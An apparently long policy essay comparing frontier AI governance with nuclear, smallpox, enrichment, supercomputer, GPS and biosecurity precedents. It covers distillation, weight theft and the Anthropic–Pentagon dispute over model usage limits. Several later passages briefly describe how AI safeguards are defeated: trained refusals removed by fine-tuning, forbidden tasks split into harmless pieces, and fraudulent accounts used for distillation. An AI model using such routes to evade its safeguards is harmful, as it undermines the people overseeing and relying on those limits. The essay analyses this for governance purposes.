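The American cut-off was only part of the reason Britain built its own bomb. In November 1945, nine months before the Act, Winston Churchill told Parliament he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and no one challenged him. But the cut-off left Britain without an alternative, because NATO was still more than two years away and ministers could not count on American bombs to protect them. The United States gained little from withholding information, because the British scientists had gone home already knowing much of it. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, Congress amended the law in 1958 and the two countries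 began to cooperate again.

The monopoly also failed to stop the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949 with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team. American ownership of every plant and all the material had maintained a world monopoly for four years.

At home, the US government gave up ownership gradually. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors under licence and allowed agreements for cooperation with other countries, but the government kept title to the nuclear material. Congress ended automatic government title to material at licensed plants in 1964, according to the notes on the statute at CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. By 2010, the US Code exempted licensed production plants from the rule that the government must own them. A licence holder has more freedom than a contractor, but the government can still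 set conditions and withdraw the licence, and it does not have to pay for the plant.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Monopoly can also follow from an agreement to get rid of most existing copies. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, many laboratories still had samples of the virus. In 1978 one of them, at the University of Birmingham in England, was probably the source of an infection that killed a photographer who worked in the same building. WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two acknowledged holders remained, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Moscow institute. Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

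Only two laboratories may hold the smallpox virus, and no other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of its genome. A WHO committee reviews proposals to work with live virus, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories, usually every two years. Other countries get the vaccines, tests and drugs that the research helps to produce. WHO members have debated destroying the last stocks many times and have always put it off.

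This arrangement has survived the end of the Soviet Union and several bad periods in relations between Washington and Moscow, and there has been no known escape from either laboratory. But most countries lost nothing by giving up their samples, because almost nobody had a commercial or medical reason to keep the virus once the disease was gone. Few governments would feel the same about giving up a frontier AI model.

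The inspections also check only whether a laboratory can contain the virus and prevent theft. They are not designed to find a weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the ton in the 1980s, while it was one of the two trusted holders. If he was right, limiting the number of holders reduced the risk of accidents and theft but did not restrain one of them.

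No one can be sure that the count is complete, either. In 2014 staff found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox in a US government storeroom in Maryland, and two contained live virus. A Canadian team has since built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of manufactured DNA, which suggests that having a sample may eventually matter less than knowing the sequence.

Model weights can be copied, and more virus can be grown from a vial, while leaving the original unchanged. An accountant at an enrichment plant can look for missing kilograms of uranium, but a similar check would not detect this kind of copying.

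### Enriched fuel without the centrifuge

Most countries with nuclear power have never needed the technology to enrich uranium, because they can buy the service. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo and pooled their work on enrichment centrifuges. Their joint company, Urenco, enriches uranium for power companies in many countries. A customer supplies uranium, pays for the work and gets it back ready to be made into fuel, without learning how to build a centrifuge. The three governments oversee Urenco through a joint committee and must all agree before the technology goes to anyone else.

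In the United States, Urenco has gone further and put its machines on the customer's territory. Its plant in New Mexico began operating in 2010 under an agreement that the four governments signed in 1992. The centrifuges arrive as sealed units that the plant's American operators may not open. The operators can feed gas in, take enriched gas out and monitor the machines' performance, while the supplier's staff handle anything that would reveal the design. The agreement also limits the plant to peaceful uses. The United States therefore depends on European machines for much of its reactor fuel and has to get enriched uranium for military use from other sources.

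The arrangement has held partly because it has suited both sides. American power companies get fuel from a domestic plant, and the United States has other ways of learning to build centrifuges. A government that badly wanted the design could open the machines and accept the diplomatic consequences. Sealing a unit makes copying slower and more obvious, which is enough protection between allies but might not be between rivals.

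Iran's experience with Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, shows the risk of shared ownership for a client. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent about a billion dollars towards Eurodif's plant and acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake. The stake was supposed to entitle Iran to enriched uranium but gave it no access to the enrichment technology. After the revolution of 1979 the new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later asked for fuel, France refused. The two countries argued over the money until 1991, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from its share.

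Iranian officials have often used this history to argue that their country must enrich uranium itself. This argument serves their interests, and Iran's secret purchases of centrifuge technology make it hard to believe that it wanted only a reliable supply of fuel. Still, Iran had no control over the plant and found that the value of its shares depended on its relations with France.

One remedy is to guarantee supply. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of excerpts by various writers, describes two such measures: jointly owned plants in which the technology holder does not share its methods, and a fuel bank for when supplies fail for reasons unrelated to proliferation. The IAEA now has such a bank in Kazakhstan. It received its first uranium in 2019 and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough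 to fill one large reactor. A country may buy from the bank if it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government, and if the IAEA is satisfied with its safeguards record. The reserve is small for a country with many reactors, but it makes it harder for a supplier to use a cut-off as a threat.

### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

Employees of Urenco's suppliers could learn its methods, even though its customers could not. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within days FDO sent him to the plant at Almelo, although he had no clearance to visit it.

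Khan spent about sixteen days there in late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, helping to translate German design documents for the newest centrifuges. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him, and in 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. That December he left for Pakistan and did not come back. He took copies of centrifuge designs and the names of nearly a hundred companies that supplied parts and materials.

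The list of companies may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan could not make many of the components, so it bought them in Europe, often from firms on the list and often legally, because export control lists covered complete centrifuges better than special steel or vacuum valves. Even so, Pakistan needed years to produce weapons-grade uranium and did not test a bomb until 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

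Three governments had agreed by treaty to control transfers of the technology, but none of their officials approved this one. It became possible through a subcontractor's ordinary decision about who should translate some documents. This makes the 1946 American rule against unauthorised subcontracting look sensible, although clearance can also fail, as it did with Fuchs, whom the British government had cleared. An AI developer has similar exposure through the people who build its servers, run its data centres and test its models, many of whom are not on its payroll.

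### Hosted access, distillation and stolen weights

Selling hosted access to an AI model is similar to selling enriched fuel, because the developer keeps the weights. A rough equivalent of the sealed centrifuge is a model that runs on protected hardware in the customer's own data centre, with its weights encrypted so that the customer can use them but not read them.

Supplying access to a model differs from supplying reactor fuel in what the customer can learn. A power company learns nothing about centrifuges from burning reactor fuel, even over thirty years. But a customer who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the answers have to leave the machine for the model to be useful.

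American companies and officials made several accusations of this kind in 2026. In February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still training on the outputs of American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

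The Chinese embassy in Washington called this unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said that China takes intellectual property seriously. Critics elsewhere pointed out that American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and that those developers also use distillation, a standard technique, on their own models. These replies mostly concern whether the practice is unfair. Outsiders can't easily establish whether it happened, because the accusers hold the account records.

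If each of the 16 million exchanges contained a thousand tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. That is far too little to replace basic training, but it could be very useful to a developer that already has a strong model and wants good examples of, say, how to fix a program in many steps. Distillation on this scale would therefore help a competitor that has its own chips and engineers much more than one that has neither.

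There is also some evidence that learning from a rival's model does not close the whole gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved attacking real flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. This was a single benchmark, and the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Still, if Moonshot did learn from Claude, it had not caught up in this skill.

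Unlike an enrichment company, an AI developer has to worry about how many answers it sells, because customers can use them to train a competing model. The developer can make this distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting their usage and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and a buyer can spread its requests over many accounts or go through a reseller.

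Theft of the weights would be much worse. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in less than two hours. Pakistan had to build a factory after Khan arrived with his documents, but someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Stopping states was harder still. Companies may have improved since then, but a developer that doesn't share its weights keeps the technology with few holders only if its security is good enough.

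### Proposals for a joint AI project

If a few companies cannot protect frontier models, or if nobody trusts them with that much power, governments could move the work into a joint project. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most ambitious version, in which a multinational consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would share the main advantage of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, because any other training run above a certain size would be a violation whatever its purpose. It would also need a way to detect such runs, and chips are less reliable evidence of a violation than uranium mines because they have many other uses.

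Belfield suggests that the United States lead a public-private partnership with its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at a few heavily protected sites, and members would join partly to get access to advanced chips. He argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single country.

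INTELSAT is a precedent from satellite communications. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries formed it in 1964, and it built the first worldwide satellite communications network and remained an international body until 2001. Members shared the ownership and profits, and engineers taught many of them to build ground stations, but a few countries kept the rockets, which could also serve as missiles. The United States was several years ahead, and the others could get telephone and television links more cheaply by joining than by building their own.

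A joint AI project would have more trouble separating what members share from what they do not. A ground station is useful without a rocket factory, but a member with its own copy of the weights has the whole model. Giving every member a copy would multiply the chances of theft, while keeping all the copies in one country would let that country take control at any time. Baruch estimated that the rest of the world would have up to a year to react if a country seized a nuclear plant, but a government that seized the weights and the chips to run them could use the model the same day.

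Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, so for years the project would look to China much as the American monopoly looked to Stalin. China could respond by speeding up its own programme. The offer of access in return for restraint also works only if the other side believes it, and Hatz argues in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that intense competition makes it hard for a leading country to promise credibly that it will use its lead to reduce risk.

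The concern about concentrated power applies even if every member is an ally. An excerpt in AI Safety Fundamentals argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops helping. If so, whoever controls the only frontier project could keep getting stronger relative to everyone else, including its own citizens. Several competing developers would at least give customers an alternative and officials a second opinion. Supporters of a joint project can reply that competition also pushes developers to cut corners on safety. The choice depends a lot on which danger seems worse. Good voting rules would help only as long as the country with the data centres obeyed them.

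A joint project would also be politically difficult. According to the same compilation, radical plans for atomic energy gained wide but fragile support after 1945, because a terrible war had just ended and everyone had seen what the bomb could do. Governments also owned the nuclear industry then. To merge today's AI projects, they would have to persuade or force some of the world's richest companies to give up their most valuable product.

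### Clients who can be cut off

Countries without a frontier developer already depend on those that have one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

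Britain in 1946 and Iran in the 1980s could at least build something of their own, though at great expense and over many years. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries cannot do the same in AI. They report that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A country that spent heavily to match today's best model could find itself well behind by the time it finished. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep models with published weights in reserve. They add that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings that a country can fix without a frontier model.

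An AI version of the fuel bank would be hard to design. The IAEA can store uranium for years and release it without giving anyone the means to enrich more. Hosted access cannot be stored this way, because it ends when the supplier withdraws it. A reserve that outlasted the supplier's withdrawal would have to contain the model weights, which are the technology the supplier wanted to keep to itself, and it would need new weights every few months to stay useful.

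Published weights avoid this problem, because no one can take them back. But the strongest models with published weights now come mainly from Chinese companies, including some that the United States accuses of distillation. The United States might object if an ally relied on these models to protect itself from another cut-off. The ally would also have no guarantee that Moonshot or DeepSeek would keep publishing their best models.

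## Dividing civilian from military use

Anyone who supplies reactor fuel, supercomputers or answers from an AI model has to decide whether customers may use them for military work, and how to tell if they do. Since the 1950s governments have tried promises, site inspections, formal exemptions, rules about who may operate a machine, and civilian services that work less well than the military version. None of these fully separated civilian from military use. AI is harder still, because the same model can serve both civilian and military users.

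### Peaceful-use promises and India's reactors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material in peaceful use under IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament. Because the treaty distinguishes civilian from military use by purpose, these states may enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as they declare the work and make no nuclear explosives. A state can therefore get close to a bomb without breaking the treaty, and it can withdraw on three months' notice.

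India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had the right to inspect. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

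The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken any promise. The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and release natural gas, and Article V of the treaty offered members the benefits of such explosions. Inspectors at CIRUS could have reported where the plutonium went, but they could not have settled whether a nuclear explosion counted as a peaceful use. Canada had warned India in 1971 that an explosion using Canadian supplies would make it reconsider its help, and it suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test. The main exporting countries soon formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

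Thirty years later India and the United States tried to separate civilian from military use by site. A plan India published in 2006 would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to get them under earlier supply deals, so the plan extended safeguards to eight more. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to countries that keep some facilities closed to inspectors.

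Inspectors can check that imported uranium stays in India's 14 inspected reactors, but they can't stop India from using the imports to free its own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use all of it. If it starts importing 250 tonnes for the inspected reactors, it can use 250 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons without diverting any of the imports. Critics of the deal made this argument when India was short of uranium. India also decides whether each new reactor it builds is civilian or military. Supporters replied that India already had the bomb and that inspectors would at least see more of its industry than before.

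### The naval exemption in paragraph 14

The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so a member without nuclear weapons may power a submarine with a reactor. When states drafted the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s, some, including Italy and the Netherlands, wanted to keep this option. Paragraph 14 of the agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use.

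Before a state removes nuclear material from safeguards for a military activity, it must tell the IAEA about the activity, confirm that no earlier peaceful-use promise covers the material, and promise not to make explosives with it. The state and the IAEA then agree when safeguards will stop and restart, and how the state will report the total amount and composition of the exempt material. The IAEA neither approves the military activity nor learns classified details about it. Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use.

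Australia may be among the first countries to use the exemption. Under AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own with British help. British and American naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium and need no refuelling for about thirty years, so inspectors could not examine the fuel during that time.

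Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and the reactors will arrive as welded units. To get at the uranium, it would have to cut a submarine open and chemically process the fuel, which its allies would notice. The greater worry is who uses the exemption next. Brazil wants to build its own submarine reactor and enrich the fuel itself, though to a much lower level, under a similar clause in its safeguards agreement. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors in the future. A country with its own enrichment plant could use the exemption to move material out of inspectors' sight without that material being sealed inside a reactor.

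Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on a paragraph 14 arrangement in 2022 and Australia did so in 2023. Both were still negotiating in 2025. No country had used paragraph 14 before, so the terms they get will matter to every later applicant.

### Conditions on a supercomputer

In the 1980s India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, on which its harvests depend. American officials feared that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles or to break codes. The United States refused to sell the two-processor model India had asked for, but in 1987 it agreed to sell a less powerful single-processor one for a weather centre in New Delhi. The conditions restricted the machine to weather and related research and barred people who worked on sensitive programmes from using it. The surveillance and auditing software that Goodman and colleagues describe was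 meant to enforce such limits.

Distinguishing civilian from military use is demanding work for a supervisor. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how pressure and motion in each cell change over time. A program that simulates the implosion of a bomb does much the same with metal and explosive. The supervisor can't tell the two apart by the hours of computing they use, and has to understand the program or trust the people running it.

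Nobody has shown publicly that India misused the Cray. But in 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to build supercomputers at home, and by 1991 the centre had built PARAM from many linked commercial processors. American conditions did not apply to PARAM. Conditions on operation can hold for as long as a buyer needs the seller's machine, but they also give the buyer a reason to find an alternative.

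### A worse signal for civilians

The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets a receiver work out its position from its distance to several satellites. The US military built the system and in 1990 began deliberately adding errors to the civilian signal, mainly by varying the timing of the satellites' clocks. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors. This policy, called selective availability, was meant to stop an enemy from using the free signal to guide weapons. Under it, civilians were promised a horizontal accuracy of about 100 metres 95 per cent of the time.

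Civilian engineers found a way round it called differential correction. They put a receiver at a spot whose exact position they knew, so that they could calculate its true distance from each satellite and compare this with the distance it measured:

correction = true distance − measured distance

If the true distance was 20,200,000 metres and the receiver measured 20,200,060, the correction was −60 metres. The station broadcast this figure, and nearby ships added it to their own measurements. The method worked because the error came from the satellite, so it was almost the same for every receiver in the area. The US Coast Guard ran a network of correction stations that removed the error another part of the government was deliberately adding, and gave ships an accuracy of 10 metres or better.

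During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal because it had too few military receivers and many troops were carrying civilian ones. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the policy of adding errors within ten years, and he did so on 1 May 2000. By then civilian industries depended on GPS, Europe was planning its own satellite system, and the Pentagon had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region instead of degrading it worldwide. At one fixed receiver, 95 per cent of readings fell within 45 metres of the true position before the change and within about 6 metres afterwards.

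### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has had a separate version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the dispute between Anthropic and the department developed. The department's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

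In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

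Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Days later Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
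|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted over a contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The same article warns that on this reading, a software company that can cut off a customer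 for not paying could also be a supply-chain risk.

The courts also described Anthropic's power over the model differently. Judge Lin found that the limits on the department's use were purely contractual. Once Claude Gov is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can train refusals into a model before delivery and have no control over it afterwards. There is less evidence that the military encountered such refusals. The refusals Judge Lin examined were at the Centers for Disease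 Control and Prevention, and they occurred because the agency was using the commercial model.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

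### Memorandum 11

While the cases were in court, the President turned the department's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. These agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or make significant changes to it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

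The memorandum clearly rules out a remote off switch. It is less clear about a written promise not to use a model for some purpose, because a promise doesn't let the supplier stop anything. Hegseth had already addressed such promises in January, when he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Memorandum 11 also forbids unlawful surveillance and requires the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum makes agency heads and commanders responsible for respecting those liberties, so their protection depends largely on whether anyone outside the chain of command can check compliance.

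### Who should set the limits

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own limits, the rules for fighting a war would depend on which company won the contract. Commanders also need to know in advance what a system will do. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the California court that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would work poorly in the middle of a battle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he accepts that the military makes operational decisions. He describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

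Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells and is well placed to know where its product fails. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The department remained free to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, objected that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

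The American government already accepts limits from suppliers, such as the peaceful-use condition on Urenco's plant in New Mexico. Other governments imposed that condition, which makes it easier to defend than one set by a company. But the Pentagon also seems able to work with an AI company that sets limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

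The government has the better argument about who should make the final decision on military use. That argument supports choosing another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to defence.

### Whether anything can replace a physical line

Usage rules for a model are promises, like India's promise to Canada. Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude Gov to do, so it would probably learn of a violation from a leak or a news report. Even then, it could only refuse to supply the next copy, because it could not withdraw the one already in use. The two sides could also disagree about what the rules mean. If a system picks targets and a human approves them in two seconds, Anthropic might consider it autonomous while the department might not.

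A separate model version can do more, because refusals trained into it work even when nobody is monitoring its use. But the model has to recognise a forbidden task from the request, which is hard when the same task, such as matching faces in a crowd, could help to find a lost child or to track protesters. A user can also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and researchers have repeatedly done so with published models at little cost. If the civilian version is deliberately made weaker, users can make up for what is missing with help from elsewhere, as they can with the civilian GPS signal.

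Separate computers protect military secrets and show who is using a model, but not what they are using it for. Separation also still allows civilian supplies to free up resources for military use, as it does with India's reactors. A developer's civilian business provides money and research that help build the model the developer later copies onto a classified network.

Dasdan's objection that nobody can separate civilian from military AI counts against all three. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level of uranium, but the same model weights on the same chips can answer a civilian request and a military one within a second. Any attempt to separate the two uses inside the model therefore depends on a promise or on a guess about what the user intends.

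This seems right about the model itself, but the uses Anthropic objected to require more than a model. An autonomous weapon needs sensors, a launcher and software that connects them to the model, and officials can inspect and test all of these before they approve the weapon. Mass surveillance needs large collections of data about people, and a legislature or court can restrict who may assemble or search that data. Elected governments could set limits at these points, and the limits would apply whichever company supplied the model.

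Someone would still have to check how the system is used. Claude Gov already records risk scores for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see them. Auditors with security clearance who don't answer to the commanders using the system could review the scores without the department revealing its secrets to a supplier.

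## Limiting what rivals learn from people, papers and joint work

A. Q. Khan stole his centrifuge designs, but most knowledge leaves a large programme openly. Scientists publish papers, companies hire foreign staff, and engineers from rival countries work on the same project. A government can restrict all of this, but doing so may hold back the people who keep its own programme ahead.

### Restricted data and the Progressive case

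The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which was secret from the moment it existed. Most other official secrets begin when an official decides to classify something. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power. Such data stayed secret until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Congress kept the category in the 1954 Act. On a literal reading, a student who works out part of a bomb design from library books has created restricted data and may not pass it on.

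The advantage of this rule is that officials don't have to spot a dangerous idea in time to classify it. But it also applies to people who never agreed to keep a secret. In 1979 the US government tried to enforce it against one of them, Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance. He had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article.

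In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article, an order American courts very rarely give. He accepted that the article was not a set of building instructions, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. Wrongly stopping the article would restrict free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

The case led other people to look for the same information. One researcher found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library; officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the history of the bomb, put much of the same material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article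 in its November issue. No appeal court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally apply the restricted data rule to someone like Morland.

The injunction delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. The injunction was always likely to fail, because anyone patient enough could repeat Morland's work. As far as anyone knows, publication did less damage than Judge Warren feared, because a country that understands the hydrogen bomb still needs the material and a factory to build one.

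### The H5N1 papers

Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. Two US-funded teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, tested that policy in 2011. Each had found that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although mild cases probably went uncounted.

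In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, but it could not order them to. The board wanted scientists who watched for new flu strains or developed vaccines to receive the full papers privately, but nobody found a workable way to do so. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified, and American officials ran into problems with their own export and freedom-of-information laws.

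In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions that clarified the risks and benefits. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. European rules control the export of knowledge about certain dangerous viruses but exempt basic scientific research. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012, and both papers were out by the end of June. His employer still challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, ruling that the research had a practical aim and so wasn't exempt. An appeal court set that ruling aside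 in 2015 for procedural reasons, without settling whether such research needs a licence.

By the time the board gave its first advice, Fouchier had described his findings at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the papers. Deciding whether to keep research secret is easier before an experiment starts. In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy of reviewing the risks of such research while it was being planned or funded, instead of waiting for a finished paper.

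### Foreign staff and deemed exports

Under US export rules, showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The employer has to check whether the technology is on the control list, find out the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and see whether an export to that country would need a licence. A company in California might therefore be free to show a chip design to a German engineer but need a licence to show it to a Chinese colleague. US permanent residents and refugees are exempt, as is published information.

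An employer with unlicensed staff usually writes a technology control plan. The plan lists the controlled files and rooms, the people who may use them, and the measures for keeping everyone else out. These measures might include separate computer accounts, locked laboratories, and a check of the guest list before a technical meeting.

Citizenship does not reliably predict who will pass on a secret. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, was a British citizen. Foreign staff can also be a risk. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with copying hundreds of confidential files about its AI computers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

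But excluding people can send knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a Communist. The American government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the Chinese missile programme.

AI companies faced this problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's licence requirement for two Anthropic models also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access until the department lifted the requirement on 30 June. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models at American companies, but dropped the idea after industry objected. Memorandum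 11 takes a different approach, listing help with vetting staff among the things the government can offer AI companies.

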